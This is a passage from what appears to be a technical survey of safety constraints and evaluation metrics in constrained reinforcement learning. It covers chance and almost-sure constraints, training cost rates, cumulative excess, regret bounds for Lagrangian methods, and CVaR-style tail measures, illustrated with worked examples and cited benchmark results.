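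The table lists these constraints with a budget of *d* = 25, a maximum probability of $\delta$ = 5% and a per-step threshold of $\xi$ = 0. The last column uses the frequencies from the 100 evaluation episodes as the true probabilities, although a true rate can be above zero even if none of those episodes has a violation.

| Constraint | Requirement | Rate it limits | Policies that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
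| Mean-cost constraint | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$ | None directly | A, B |
| Joint chance constraint | $P(\text{any unsafe step}) \le \delta$ | Episode violation rate | B |
| Chance constraint on the budget | $P(C > d) \le \delta$ | Over-budget rate | A, B |
| Almost-sure budget | $P(C \le d) = 1$ | Over-budget rate, to zero | A |
| Almost-sure per-step constraint | $P(c_t \le \xi) = 1$ for every $t$ | Share of unsafe steps, to zero | None |

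*Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a constraint of the per-step kind for teams of agents in continuous time. A function of the team's state must stay at or below zero at every future moment. The algorithm therefore tracks the highest value this function will reach, so good moments cannot make up for a bad one. But the value the algorithm has to learn jumps where the constraint starts to fail, which makes it hard for a neural network to approximate. Much of the paper is about rewriting the problem to remove that jump.

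In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues argue for constraints that hold almost surely or with high probability. They give the example of Mars rovers, where one violation could end the mission, so safety on average is not enough. Their method, MASE, estimates the cost of each action along with a margin of error. The agent may choose only actions whose cost stays within the limit even at the top of that margin. If no action qualifies, the agent triggers an emergency stop, which resets the environment and carries a penalty.

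MASE was tested on two Safety Gym tasks with a budget of 20, five seeds and obstacles in fixed positions. The results include the highest episodic cost as well as the average. The highest cost is the natural check for an almost-sure budget, since a single episode above *d* violates it. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget both during and after training. Sauté RL, an earlier method for almost-sure budgets, was much safer but still exceeded it in some episodes. MASE stayed within budget in every episode, but its final return was lower than that of the other methods.

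The emergency stop explains some of this result, because an episode that ends early has less time to collect cost. Outside a simulator, a person may have to do the reset, which Wachi and colleagues (2023) acknowledge can be expensive, or undesirable in a hazardous place. Their proofs guarantee safety only with high probability, and only if the margins of error are valid.

### Which constraints imply which

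If every episode's cost is at most *d*, the average cost is too, so an almost-sure budget implies the mean-cost constraint. Policy B shows that the converse is false.

In their survey, Wachi and colleagues use two definitions to work out less obvious relations between constraints. Constraint X *transforms* into constraint Y if, for any thresholds in X, there are thresholds in Y that admit exactly the same policies. Y is a *conservative approximation* of X if every policy that satisfies Y also satisfies X, but some policies satisfy X and fail Y. A designer can then enforce Y to guarantee X, but this rules out some acceptable policies.

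They prove that an almost-sure budget transforms into an almost-sure per-step constraint whose threshold changes over time. The threshold is the unspent part of the budget. Without discounting, it follows the rule

$$\eta_0 = d, \qquad \eta_{t+1} = \eta_t - c_t,$$

and the constraint is $c_t \le \eta_t$ at every step. With 0-or-1 costs and *d* = 25, the agent may take 25 unsafe steps whenever it likes. After that, $\eta_t$ is zero and every further step has to be safe. MASE uses this conversion on Safety Gym, because the cost of the next step is easier to estimate than the cost of a whole episode.

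The mean-cost constraint has a similar counterpart, which limits the expected cost of each step:

$$\mathbb{E}[c_t] \le \mathbb{E}[\eta_t] \quad \text{for every } t.$$

This equivalence is limited because the thresholds depend on the cost the policy has already incurred, and no fixed schedule of limits can replace them. For example, limiting the expected cost of each of 1,000 steps to 0.025 guarantees an average of at most 25 per episode. But it also rules out a policy that is unsafe for the first 25 steps and safe afterward, whose average is also 25.

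For the joint chance constraint, they prove only a conservative approximation. By Boole's inequality, limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to $\delta$ also keeps the chance of any unsafe step within $\delta$. The survey reports that the joint chance constraint is very hard to solve directly, and that researchers planning for space-exploration robots have used this approximation instead. The approximation can be far too strict when violations cluster. Policy B has a 5% chance of a violation and just passes a 5% limit, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 15, which is 300 times the approximation's limit of 0.05.

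The survey separates constraints on expectations from almost-sure constraints. The 2023 paper by Wachi and colleagues goes further and converts a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states into an almost-sure per-step constraint, by redefining the cost of a step as the probability that the state is unsafe. The converted constraint therefore limits a probability and does not guarantee that unsafe visits never happen. The survey's division is more useful for a reader who wants to know what a constraint rules out in a single episode.

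### Evaluating against zero

If any violation could be catastrophic, the obvious target for all these rates is zero. Zhang and colleagues (2022) used that target in a comparison across six tasks, including moving a four-legged robot under a speed limit, keeping a quadrotor inside a permitted area, and driving a car in traffic. They assigned each unsafe step a cost of 1 and judged final policies against a cost of zero.

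They argue that a mean-cost constraint with a budget near zero is a poor way to prevent violations. An agent easily breaks such a constraint over thousands of steps, and the episode's total cost gives little indication of which actions were at fault. They trained CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian with *d* = 0 to balance a pole on a cart within limits on the pole's angle and speed of rotation. All three failed to improve at the task and still incurred costs. This evidence comes from one task, and the successful method in the comparison was their own, but the result agrees with later findings from GUARD.

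Their alternative limits the expected discounted future cost at *every* state the agent visits to 0.1 in all tasks. Their method, Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), takes an action proposed by a neural network and makes up to 20 small adjustments to it, stopping once its predicted future cost is within the limit. The main advantage is early warning, since a car may need to brake 20 time steps before it reaches an obstacle. However, with a discount factor of 0.99, the limit still allows a 10% chance of a violation at the current step, or a 27% chance of one 100 steps ahead, if no other costs are expected.

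In tests, 0.00% of USL's steps were unsafe on the pole-balancing task, 0.17% with the quadrotor, 0.63% with the four-legged robot and 0.85% with the car. For an algorithm that ignored cost, the figures were 12.89%, 48.40%, 95.34% and 3.81%. USL removed most of the unsafe steps, and Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe its cost as almost zero. But if the quadrotor flew episodes of 1,000 steps, a rate of 0.17% per step could mean that anywhere from 0.17% to 100% of episodes had a violation, or 82% if the steps were independent. The share of episodes without a violation would have been more relevant, because the evaluation's premise is that a single violation may be catastrophic.

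### Violation magnitude and severity

An over-budget rate leaves out the size of the excess, so an episode that costs 26 counts the same as one that costs 1,000. Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore report a violation magnitude next to the rate. They define it as the average excess among the episodes that are over budget:

$$\text{magnitude} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{over}}}\sum_{i:\,C_i > d} (C_i - d),$$

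where $N_{\text{over}}$ is the number of such episodes. For policy B the magnitude is 275, and for policy C it is 5. Policy A has no episodes over budget, so its magnitude is undefined.

Researchers can also divide the same sum by the total number of episodes. The result equals the over-budget rate times the magnitude, which is 0 for A, 13.75 for B and 5 for C.

The magnitude as defined can rise when a policy becomes safer, because it is averaged over only the episodes that violate the budget. If ten episodes exceed the budget by 5 and one exceeds it by 100, the magnitude is 150/11, or about 13.6. If further training eliminates only the ten mild violations, the magnitude rises to 100. Dividing by all episodes avoids this problem, but frequent small excesses can then produce the same value as rare large ones.

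The results printed in the ADRC paper seem to average the magnitude over all episodes, despite the definition. On a task in which the model race car has to press buttons, DDPG with the PID rule was over budget in 88.26% of training episodes, with a magnitude of 20.12 and an average cost of 44.62. If the magnitude were averaged only over the episodes that exceeded the budget, those episodes would have an average cost of 45.12 (the budget plus the magnitude). The other episodes would then have to average about 41 to give an overall average of 44.62, but that is also over budget. Dividing by all episodes makes the numbers consistent.

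On the swimming robot, TRPO with the PID rule has a violation rate of 35.43% and a magnitude of 1.78, while TRPO with the ADRC rule has a lower rate, 11.30%, but a higher magnitude, 2.44. If these magnitudes are averages over all episodes, dividing them by the rates gives the average excess of an over-budget episode, which is about 5 with PID and 22 with ADRC. Violations would then be about a third as frequent with ADRC but roughly four times as large. A designer who cares most about the worst cases might therefore prefer PID, though CVaR, the average over the worst episodes, would measure those cases more directly.

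Magnitude measures only cost, so when costs are 0 or 1, neither magnitude nor the violation rates distinguish a graze from a crash. This is the standard objection to counting violations, and it is serious when some violations are trivial and others destroy the machine.

Counting violations doesn't require anyone to decide how many grazes equal one crash, which is why Zhang and colleagues (2022) chose 0-or-1 costs. Some driving researchers use graded costs, such as the distance from the car to the edge of the road, but these depend on expert knowledge of the task and can be very hard to design for complicated tasks. A signal that marks only whether a step was unsafe can be reused from one task to the next.

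The reply works well when every violation is unacceptable, because severity then doesn't affect whether the policy passes. It works poorly for a hazard zone that a robot may clip 25 times per episode. In that case, researchers can report a separate rate for each kind of event, such as contacts below and above a certain force. They would have to choose the force that separates a graze from a crash, but they would not have to assign a numerical severity to either.

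## Safety of the final policy and cost paid during training

Two algorithms can produce equally safe policies after doing very different amounts of harm during training. Evaluation episodes measure only the safety of the final policy, so researchers also need to record the costs the agent incurred while learning.

Costs incurred during training matter most when the agent learns on real equipment. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*, point out that agents learn safety by violating constraints, and that robots are too expensive to fail that often. These costs matter less in a simulator, but Ray and colleagues still scored them there, expecting learning to move into the real world for problems that simulators reproduce badly, such as interaction with people. In that case, the simulated cost is a rough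 forecast of the harm the same algorithm would do in the real world.

The importance of training cost also depends on how long the finished policy will run. If training incurs a total cost of $C_{\text{train}}$ and the final policy then runs for $n$ episodes, the expected total is

$$C_{\text{train}} + n\,J_C(\pi_{\text{final}}).$$

Suppose one algorithm accumulates a cost of 100,000 during training and produces a policy that costs 10 per episode, while another accumulates 25,000 and produces a policy that costs 20 per episode. The second algorithm has the lower total cost until each policy has run for 7,500 episodes, and the higher total after that. If a company trains one robot and copies its policy to thousands of others, most of the total cost comes from running the final policy. If every robot learns separately in its owner's home, most of it may come from training.

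### What counts as the final policy

Researchers often report results "at convergence", meaning once learning has settled down, but they calculate these results in different ways.

The simplest way to measure the final policy's safety is to evaluate the last checkpoint, the copy of the policy saved when training stops, as Tetteh and Fleming do. This evaluates a policy that someone could deploy, but if the cost is still fluctuating, the result depends on when training stopped.

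Other papers average scores over the last part of training. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) train for 500 epochs and average over the last 100 to get their final scores. Averaging reduces noise, but the average cost can be within budget even when most of the policies exceed it.

A researcher could also evaluate many checkpoints and keep the best, such as the one with the highest return among those within budget. This is closer to what an engineer would do before deployment. However, the evaluation used to pick the checkpoint overstates how good it is. If the budget is 25 and twenty checkpoints all have a true average cost of 26, a few will probably come out below 25 by luck, and the researcher will pick one of those. Evaluating the chosen policy again on new episodes removes this bias.

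Suppose the policies at the end of a run alternate between episodic costs of 0 and 50. The last checkpoint has a cost of either 0 or 50, the average over the last epochs is 25, and the safest checkpoint has a cost of 0. With a budget of 25, the same run could be well under budget, exactly on it or far over it, depending on which of these figures is reported.

Results also depend on whether the policy still picks its actions at random during evaluation, as it does during training. Always using the most likely or the average action instead can raise or lower the cost. For example, suppose a policy takes a risky shortcut that costs 50 in about half of its episodes and a safe detour that costs nothing in the rest, for an average of about 25. Always choosing the more likely route would raise the cost to 50 if the policy slightly prefers the shortcut, or lower it to zero if it slightly prefers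 the detour.

This randomness can be part of the optimal policy rather than leftover exploration. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) explains that, under a constraint, there may be no optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Removing the randomness can therefore make an optimal policy break the constraint or earn less return.

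Yu and colleagues' method changes even more between training and evaluation. Their agent learns a model of the environment and trains on data from it, so it needs less real experience. It also learns a shield policy that considers only safety. If the main policy's action looks unsafe during training, the agent takes the shield's action instead. In evaluation, it searches for a compromise between the two actions to avoid being overly cautious. Yu and colleagues report far fewer violations during training than other methods, at comparable returns. But those violations were counted under the stricter training rule, so the compromise rule needs its own safety test.

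### Total cost and cost rate

The most direct measure of harm during training is the total cost. If the agent goes through $M$ training episodes, and episode $j$ has cost $C_j$ and $T_j$ steps, the total cost and the cost rate over training are

$$C_{\text{train}} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} C_j, \qquad \rho_c = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} C_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} T_j}.$$

Before 2019, some researchers compared training curves by eye and preferred algorithms with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Others counted how often the agent entered an unsafe state. Ray and colleagues chose the cost rate because it covers everything the agent went through, including its exploration, and not only separate test episodes.

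Their main argument is that the cost rate corresponds directly to what happened, since a lower rate means fewer unsafe events per step. It is also easier to interpret than total cost and allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. And it gives a simple check. If the average episode has $T_{\text{ep}}$ steps, then the average training episode was within budget when

$$\rho_c\,T_{\text{ep}} \le d.$$

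For 1,000-step episodes and a budget of 25, the cost rate must be at most 0.025.

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" considers counting only the costs above the budget, but rejects the idea because equal sums of costs usually mean equal amounts of risk. This is hard to square with its reason for having a budget, which is that safety stops improving meaningfully past some point. If that's true, and both costs are within the budget, a run that always costs 5 per episode is hardly safer than one that always costs 20, even though its cost rate is a quarter as high. But if every unsafe step is a real collision, the difference matters a great deal, and the cost rate is the better measure.

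Ray and colleagues concede two weaknesses of the cost rate. The first is that a very long run can dilute harm from early in training. Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 100,000 in its first million steps and none afterward. Its cost rate is 0.1 if training stops at one million steps but 0.01 if training continues to ten million, although the extra steps undo none of the damage. Reporting the total cost alongside the rate solves this problem.

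The other weakness is that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one. Ray and colleagues consider the unstable run clearly worse, but accept this flaw because the measure is simple.

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2019) compares policies by cost rate, the average cost per step over training, only if they satisfy the constraint. Given equal amounts of training, one such policy ranks above another if it has a higher return without a higher cost rate, or a lower cost rate without a lower return. Two algorithms can rank in one order by their final policies and in the opposite order by their training runs, as PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian did in the paper's results.

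The cost rate is especially useful when violations end the episode, as in Yu and colleagues' setup, because an episode's total cost is then at most 1. An agent that always crashes after 10 steps and one that always crashes after 1,000 both have an average cost of 1 per episode, but their cost rates are 0.1 and 0.001. Over a million steps of training, the first agent crashes 100,000 times and the second 1,000 times.

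### Cumulative excess and the oscillating run

Cumulative excess addresses the problem of swings by adding up only the amounts above the budget:

$$E = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \max(0,\ C_j - d).$$

An episode within budget adds nothing to the sum, so it can't offset one that exceeds the budget. The signed excess is the same sum without the maximum, so episodes under budget subtract from the total.

Consider two training runs of 1,000 episodes, each with 1,000 steps per episode and a budget of 25. In the first, the episodic cost alternates between 0 and 50. In the second, it is always 25.

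| Measure over training | Alternating run | Steady run |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Cost rate | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Signed excess | 0 | 0 |
| Cumulative excess | 12,500 | 0 |
| Training over-budget rate | 50% | 0% |
| Share of episodes with an unsafe step | 50% | 100% |

The alternating run exceeds the budget by 25 in each of 500 episodes, for a cumulative excess of 12,500. Both runs have the same cost rate and signed excess.

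Whether the alternating run did more harm depends on what the cost represents. If each unsafe step is a separate scratch on the furniture, both runs caused 25,000 scratches. If damage builds up within an episode, as when a motor overheats, 50 unsafe steps in one episode could be much worse than 25 in each of two. Cumulative excess suits the second case if the budget is near the point where damage starts.

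Tomilin and colleagues measure cumulative excess in CRAX, under the name cumulative violation. They divide it by the length of training and by the budget:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(t_1 - t_0)}\int_{t_0}^{t_1} \max\big(0,\ \hat C(t) - d\big)\,dt.$$

Here $\hat C(t)$ is the episodic cost measured after $t$ training steps, and training runs from $t_0$ to $t_1$. A value of 1 means that the average excess over the budget during training equaled the budget itself. The alternating run has a value of 0.5 because its average excess, 12.5, is half the budget. Dividing by the budget makes tasks with different budgets comparable, but it rules out a budget of zero. Dividing by the length of training brings back the dilution problem, since a long safe period lowers the value without undoing earlier harm.

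Cumulative excess also depends on how costs are averaged. If a researcher logs one average for every 20 episodes, each logged value in the alternating run is exactly 25, and the cumulative excess falls from 12,500 to 0. Policy B from the worked example, which averages 15, would also add nothing to the CRAX measure, however long training continued. A paper that reports cumulative excess therefore needs to state how many episodes were averaged into each cost before subtracting the limit.

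Tomilin and colleagues define $\hat C(t)$ as an evaluated cost. If a researcher measures it in separate test episodes with random exploration switched off, the result can miss accidents that happened only because the agent was exploring. Ray and colleagues insist on counting costs from actual training experience, which is the safer choice when training takes place in the real world.

### Fast learners in CRAX

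In CRAX, the fastest learner did much of its learning over budget. Tomilin and colleagues compared four algorithms on the first level of all eight tasks, with ten seeds each. They measured the speed of learning by reward efficiency:

$$\text{reward efficiency} = \frac{\text{average return over training}}{\text{best final return}}.$$

The best final return is the highest that any compared algorithm reached on the task. An algorithm scores close to 1 if it reaches that return early, and lower if it gets there only at the end. The score is relative to the algorithms compared, so adding a better one would lower the others' scores.

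P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks. Its mean efficiency was 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for its PID version. But P3O also had the highest cumulative excess on five tasks. The exceptions were Point Circle, where another algorithm had a higher excess, and Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, where no algorithm ever exceeded the budget.

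On Humanoid Velocity, P3O exceeded the cost budget by more than 100% on average over training. Training lasted 500 million steps, or 250,000 full-length episodes, so an average excess of 25 per episode would total 6.25 million in cost above the budget. P3O's final policy met the constraint, so a table of final results would not show this excess.

The two Lagrangian methods also differed more during training than at the end of it. The PID rule is designed to reduce cumulative excess, and the PID version had less of it than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method went over budget.

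FOCOPS was the only one of the four algorithms that stayed within budget throughout training on Humanoid Velocity, but it barely learned the task. A policy that hasn't learned to run will stay under the speed limit, so a cumulative excess of zero is a good result only if the return also rises. Even then, the budget may be too loose to constrain the policy. Plain PPO, which ignores cost, also finished within budget on both tasks where no algorithm ever exceeded it.

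Point Push and Point Circle were the only tasks on which all four algorithms noticeably exceeded the budget. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent has to discover which behaviors are unsafe before it can avoid them. A designer who wants to train on a real robot therefore has reason to supply some of that knowledge in advance, since none of the algorithms learned it on these tasks without exceeding the budget.

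### How often violations happen and how long they last

Two runs with the same cumulative excess can have very different patterns. One may exceed the budget slightly for months, while the other has a single severe episode. Belouadah and colleagues introduce three measures that describe the pattern, based on the average cost $\bar C_k$ in epoch $k$:

- **Violation frequency** is the share of epochs in which $\bar C_k$ exceeds $d$, counted only after the first 30% of training.
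- **Time to safety** is the number of epochs between the start of a violation and the return to budget.
- **Reward preservation** measures how much of its return the policy keeps while it recovers.

They designed these measures to test their algorithm, CSPO, which is meant to correct for the late reaction of the penalty weight $\lambda$. CSPO adds a penalty that acts only while the policy is over budget. This penalty is stronger where changes to the policy barely affect cost and weaker where small changes affect it a lot, because a strong correction there could overshoot.

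Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds, and report that it had consistently low violation frequency and short recovery times. They also split its violations by how strongly cost responded to changes in the policy:

| Robot | Time to safety, weak response | Time to safety, strong response |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3.63 epochs | 5.25 epochs |
| Humanoid | 2.33 epochs | 6.17 epochs |
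| HalfCheetah | 4.19 epochs | 7.45 epochs |

Recovery took longer where CSPO makes gentler corrections, as intended. Reward preservation was between 0.99 and 1.04 in all six cases, so the policies lost almost no return.

An epoch in these experiments is 20,000 steps, or 20 full-length episodes, so a recovery time of 7.45 epochs means the robot spent about 149 episodes with a policy that was over budget on average. This is fast for a simulated run of ten million steps, but a physical robot could break something in any of those episodes.

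Leaving out the first 30% of training makes sense for studying whether an algorithm becomes stable, since early violations depend largely on the untrained starting policy. But it also excludes 3,000 full-length episodes, including those in which the agent has learned least about what is dangerous. Violation frequency therefore measures stability late in training, and it can be low even if the agent committed many violations early on.

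Time to safety can also be misleading on its own. If a run's average cost alternates between 0 and 50 from one epoch to the next, every violation lasts one epoch, the shortest time possible, but half of all epochs are over budget. Like violation magnitude, the average time can rise when a run becomes safer, because eliminating the short violations leaves only the long ones. Belouadah and colleagues plot time to safety against violation frequency, which exposes both problems, but neither measure includes the size of the violations. Exceeding the budget by 1 for five epochs gives the same time to safety as exceeding it by 500 for five epochs.

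### Signed and positive-part regret

Theorists study the same difference between signed and cumulative excess. They measure a learning algorithm by its regret, which is how much worse it did over the whole of training than the best policy that satisfies the constraint. For cost, there are two versions. If the agent uses policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, then over $K$ episodes

$$R_{\text{signed}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big), \qquad R_{+} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\ J_C(\pi_k) - d\big).$$

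Signed regret (often called weak regret) lets safe policies cancel out unsafe ones, while positive-part regret (strong regret) doesn't. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) note in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that an algorithm can have zero signed regret and still be unsafe in every second episode. They argue that for a car or a drone, being too cautious in one episode doesn't make up for hitting a wall in the previous one.

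Researchers usually try to prove that regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average excess per episode then shrinks toward zero as training continues.

**Why Lagrangian methods control the signed sum.** The penalty weight in a Lagrangian method is essentially a running total of signed excess. In its basic form, the update after each episode is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big),$$

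where $\eta$ is the step size. The maximum can only make $\lambda_{k+1}$ larger, so adding up all the updates gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big) \le \frac{\lambda_{K+1} - \lambda_1}{\eta}.$$

If $\lambda$ stays below a ceiling, the signed regret can't exceed that ceiling divided by $\eta$. With a step size $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, the bound grows like $\sqrt{K}$. This is the basic argument, and full proofs also have to handle errors in the estimated costs.

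Nothing in the calculation keeps individual policies within budget. Suppose a learner can choose between a risky policy with a return of 20 and a cost of 50, and a cautious one with a return of 10 and a cost of 0. With *d* = 25, the values after the penalty are

$$\text{risky: } 20 - 25\lambda, \qquad \text{cautious: } 10 + 25\lambda.$$

They are equal at $\lambda = 0.2$. If $\lambda$ starts at 0.15 and $\eta = 0.004$, the learner picks the risky policy, which raises $\lambda$ to 0.25. It then picks the cautious policy, which lowers $\lambda$ back to 0.15, and the cycle repeats. Over 1,000 episodes this produces exactly the alternating run, with a signed regret of 0 and a positive-part regret of 12,500. A smaller step size doesn't help, because the learner still has to use the risky policy about half the time to keep $\lambda$ near 0.2.

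Signed regret for return has the same problem, because high and low episodes cancel. The best policy within budget chooses between the risky and the cautious behavior with equal probability, for an average return of 15. The learner alternates between returns of 20 and 10, so its signed regret is also zero. Summing only the shortfalls gives a regret of 2,500.

Practical Lagrangian methods change the policy gradually instead of jumping between two options, but the cost can still oscillate above and below the budget. Müller and colleagues explain that the policies converge only on average and that the last one need not converge. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also attributes the weaker guarantees to this oscillation, which keeps individual policies from even approximately satisfying the constraint.

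The signed bound is still useful when the final policy is a mixture that picks one of all the policies saved during training at random before each new episode. The expected cost of this mixture is the average of $J_C(\pi_k)$, so if the signed regret is small relative to $K$, the mixture is close to budget or below it. In the alternating run, the mixture costs exactly 25 on average, although half of its episodes cost 50.

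Efroni and colleagues proved in 2020 that one family of algorithms can keep positive-part regret to order $\sqrt{K}$ for both return and cost. Before each episode, the algorithm takes the most favorable model of the environment that fits its data so far and computes the best policy that satisfies the constraint in that model. It does this without a penalty weight, which could oscillate. The policy can exceed the true budget only to the extent that the model is wrong, and the model improves with experience.

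The drawback is that the algorithm has to solve a large linear program in every episode. The program's variables describe how often the agent takes each action in each state at each step, so 10,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps would already require 10 million variables. Efroni and colleagues also analyzed Lagrangian algorithms, which need much less computation, but could bound only their signed regret. They left open whether algorithms with such low computational demands could have the stronger guarantee.

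Müller and colleagues gave the first positive answer for an efficient algorithm that updates the policy and the penalty weight together. The algorithm rewards randomness in the policy and steadily pulls $\lambda$ toward zero. In the example with two policies, the learner would choose the risky behavior with a probability that falls smoothly as $\lambda$ rises, instead of switching completely when $\lambda$ crosses 0.2, so both the policy and the penalty could settle down. This damping shifts the solution slightly, so its strength has to be chosen carefully. In simulations of simple environments, the damped version had sublinear positive-part regret and the undamped versions did not.

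The proven rate was still slow, of order $K^{0.93}$ according to Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, who improved it to $\sqrt{K}$. Their algorithm sets the penalty weight to one of two values. The weight is zero if the current policy satisfies the constraint according to a favorable estimate of its cost, and otherwise it is

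$$\frac{L+1}{\rho},$$

where $L$ is the number of steps per episode and $\rho$ is the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the constraint. This penalty is large enough that no policy can profit from going over budget. Such abrupt changes might seem likely to make oscillation worse, but the part of the algorithm that learns the policy comes from research on environments whose rewards can change arbitrarily between episodes. One practical difficulty is that the algorithm needs $\rho$ as an input, and a designer who doesn't know the environment may not know the margin either.

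Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*, extend the theory to environments with very many states, where the agent must learn a compact description of the state during training. They prove a bound of order $K^{3/4}$ on what they call cumulative constraint violation. They calculate it by summing the signed differences and then taking the positive part of the total, so safe episodes can still cancel unsafe ones. Stradi and colleagues use almost the same name for the sum of positive parts.

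The table below compares the guarantees for cost. The third column shows the growth rate divided by the number of episodes, for a run of one million episodes. It ignores constants and logarithmic factors, so only the differences between rows are meaningful.

| Algorithm | Type of regret | Growth | Average excess after 1 million episodes | Episodes needed to halve the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
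| Efroni and colleagues, linear programs | Positive part | $K^{0.5}$ | 0.001 | 4 times as many |
| Efroni and colleagues, Lagrangian | Signed | $K^{0.5}$ | 0.001 | 4 times as many |
| Müller and colleagues | Positive part | $K^{0.93}$ | 0.38 | About 20,000 times as many |
| Stradi and colleagues | Positive part | $K^{0.5}$ | 0.001 | 4 times as many |
| Liu and colleagues | Signed | $K^{0.75}$ | 0.03 | 16 times as many |

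These are upper limits, so an algorithm may do much better in practice than its rate suggests. All but Liu and colleagues' result also assume a finite number of states. None of them covers the neural-network versions of PPO-Lagrangian or CPO that researchers run on benchmarks.

Regret bounds can also leave out some of the agent's experience. In each round, Liu and colleagues' algorithm runs its current policy once, and only that run counts toward the regret. The algorithm also collects data by following the previous policy up to some step and then taking a completely random action. It does this twice for every step of the episode, so with 1,000 steps per episode, each round has 2,000 uncounted runs. Liu and colleagues disclose this. The uncounted runs do no harm in a simulator, but on a real robot they would probably be the main danger, since each ends with a random action.

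A bound on positive-part regret limits how often the agent can use a policy that is far over budget. For example, if the positive-part regret over a million episodes is at most 1,000, at most 40 policies can exceed the budget by 25 or more. But the same total allows one policy that is unsafe at every step of a 1,000-step episode, which exceeds a budget of 25 by 975. If a single such episode would destroy the robot, the designer needs a limit on each policy, like the one Vignola and colleagues impose throughout learning, or a limit on each episode.

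A run can have zero positive-part regret and still include unsafe episodes, because the measure uses each policy's expected cost. In the example with two policies, the ideal solution takes the risky option half of the time. Its expected cost is 25, so it has no regret, but about 500 of its 1,000 episodes have a cost of 50. That is about as many bad episodes as in the alternating run, but in random order. In longer tasks, many small random choices may average out within an episode and keep each episode's cost close to 25. Neither kind of regret can be used to check this, because neither measures the distribution of episodic costs.

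## Measures of the worst episodes

Policy B's average cost of 15 is the lowest of the three example policies, but all of its cost comes from five of its 100 episodes. To measure episodes like those, researchers sort the evaluation episodes by cost and look only at the ones with the highest costs.

### Value at risk, CVaR and the maximum

The value at risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the lowest cost that no more than a share $\alpha$ of episodes exceed:

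$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{x : P(C \le x) \ge 1-\alpha\}.$$

At $\alpha$ = 10%, VaR is the 90th percentile of episodic cost. Keeping it within $d$ is the same as keeping the over-budget rate within 10%, so a limit on VaR is a chance constraint. VaR doesn't depend on how much the episodes beyond that percentile cost. Policy B's VaR at 10% is 0, and would still be 0 if its five bad episodes cost 1,000 each instead of 300.

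Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the costs in that worst share of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the $u$-quantile of episodic cost, so $F_C^{-1}(0.9)$ is the 90th percentile. To estimate CVaR from $N$ episodes, researchers sort the costs from lowest to highest, $C_{(1)} \le \dots \le C_{(N)}$, and average the last $k = \alpha N$ of them:

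$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=N-k+1}^{N} C_{(i)}.$$

With 100 episodes and $\alpha$ = 10%, the result, called the tail cost, is the average of the ten highest episode costs. The maximum episode cost is $C_{(N)}$.

| Policy | Mean cost | VaR at 10% | Tail cost (CVaR at 10%) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 15 | 0 | 150 | 300 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

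Policy B's ten worst episodes are the five that cost 300 and five that cost nothing, so their average cost is 150. B has the lowest mean cost but the highest tail cost because its cost is concentrated in a few episodes. Since costs are never negative, the tail cost always lies between the mean and ten times the mean. It equals the mean for A and C, whose costs don't vary between episodes, and ten times the mean for B, because all of B's cost falls within the worst tenth of its episodes.

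An average cost of at most 2.5 guarantees a tail cost of at most 25. A tail cost within the budget of 25 guarantees that the mean is also within budget and that at most 10% of episodes exceed it. A single episode can still far exceed the budget, since one episode that costs 250 and 99 that cost nothing give a tail cost of 25.

Some researchers use the name CVaR for a different quantity. In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024) apply it to a limit on the average excess over the budget across all episodes, which is 13.75 for policy B. The two quantities are related by

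$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\ C-d)]}{\alpha},$$

which for B gives an upper limit of 162.5, close to the true 150.

The maximum can be used to check an almost-sure budget, but it can only rise with more episodes, so comparisons need the same number of episodes for every method. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the largest violation over 10,000 evaluation episodes per method, 1,000 for each of ten seeds. An event that happens in one of every thousand episodes is almost certain to appear in that sample, but has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 episodes.

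### Tail costs of standard algorithms

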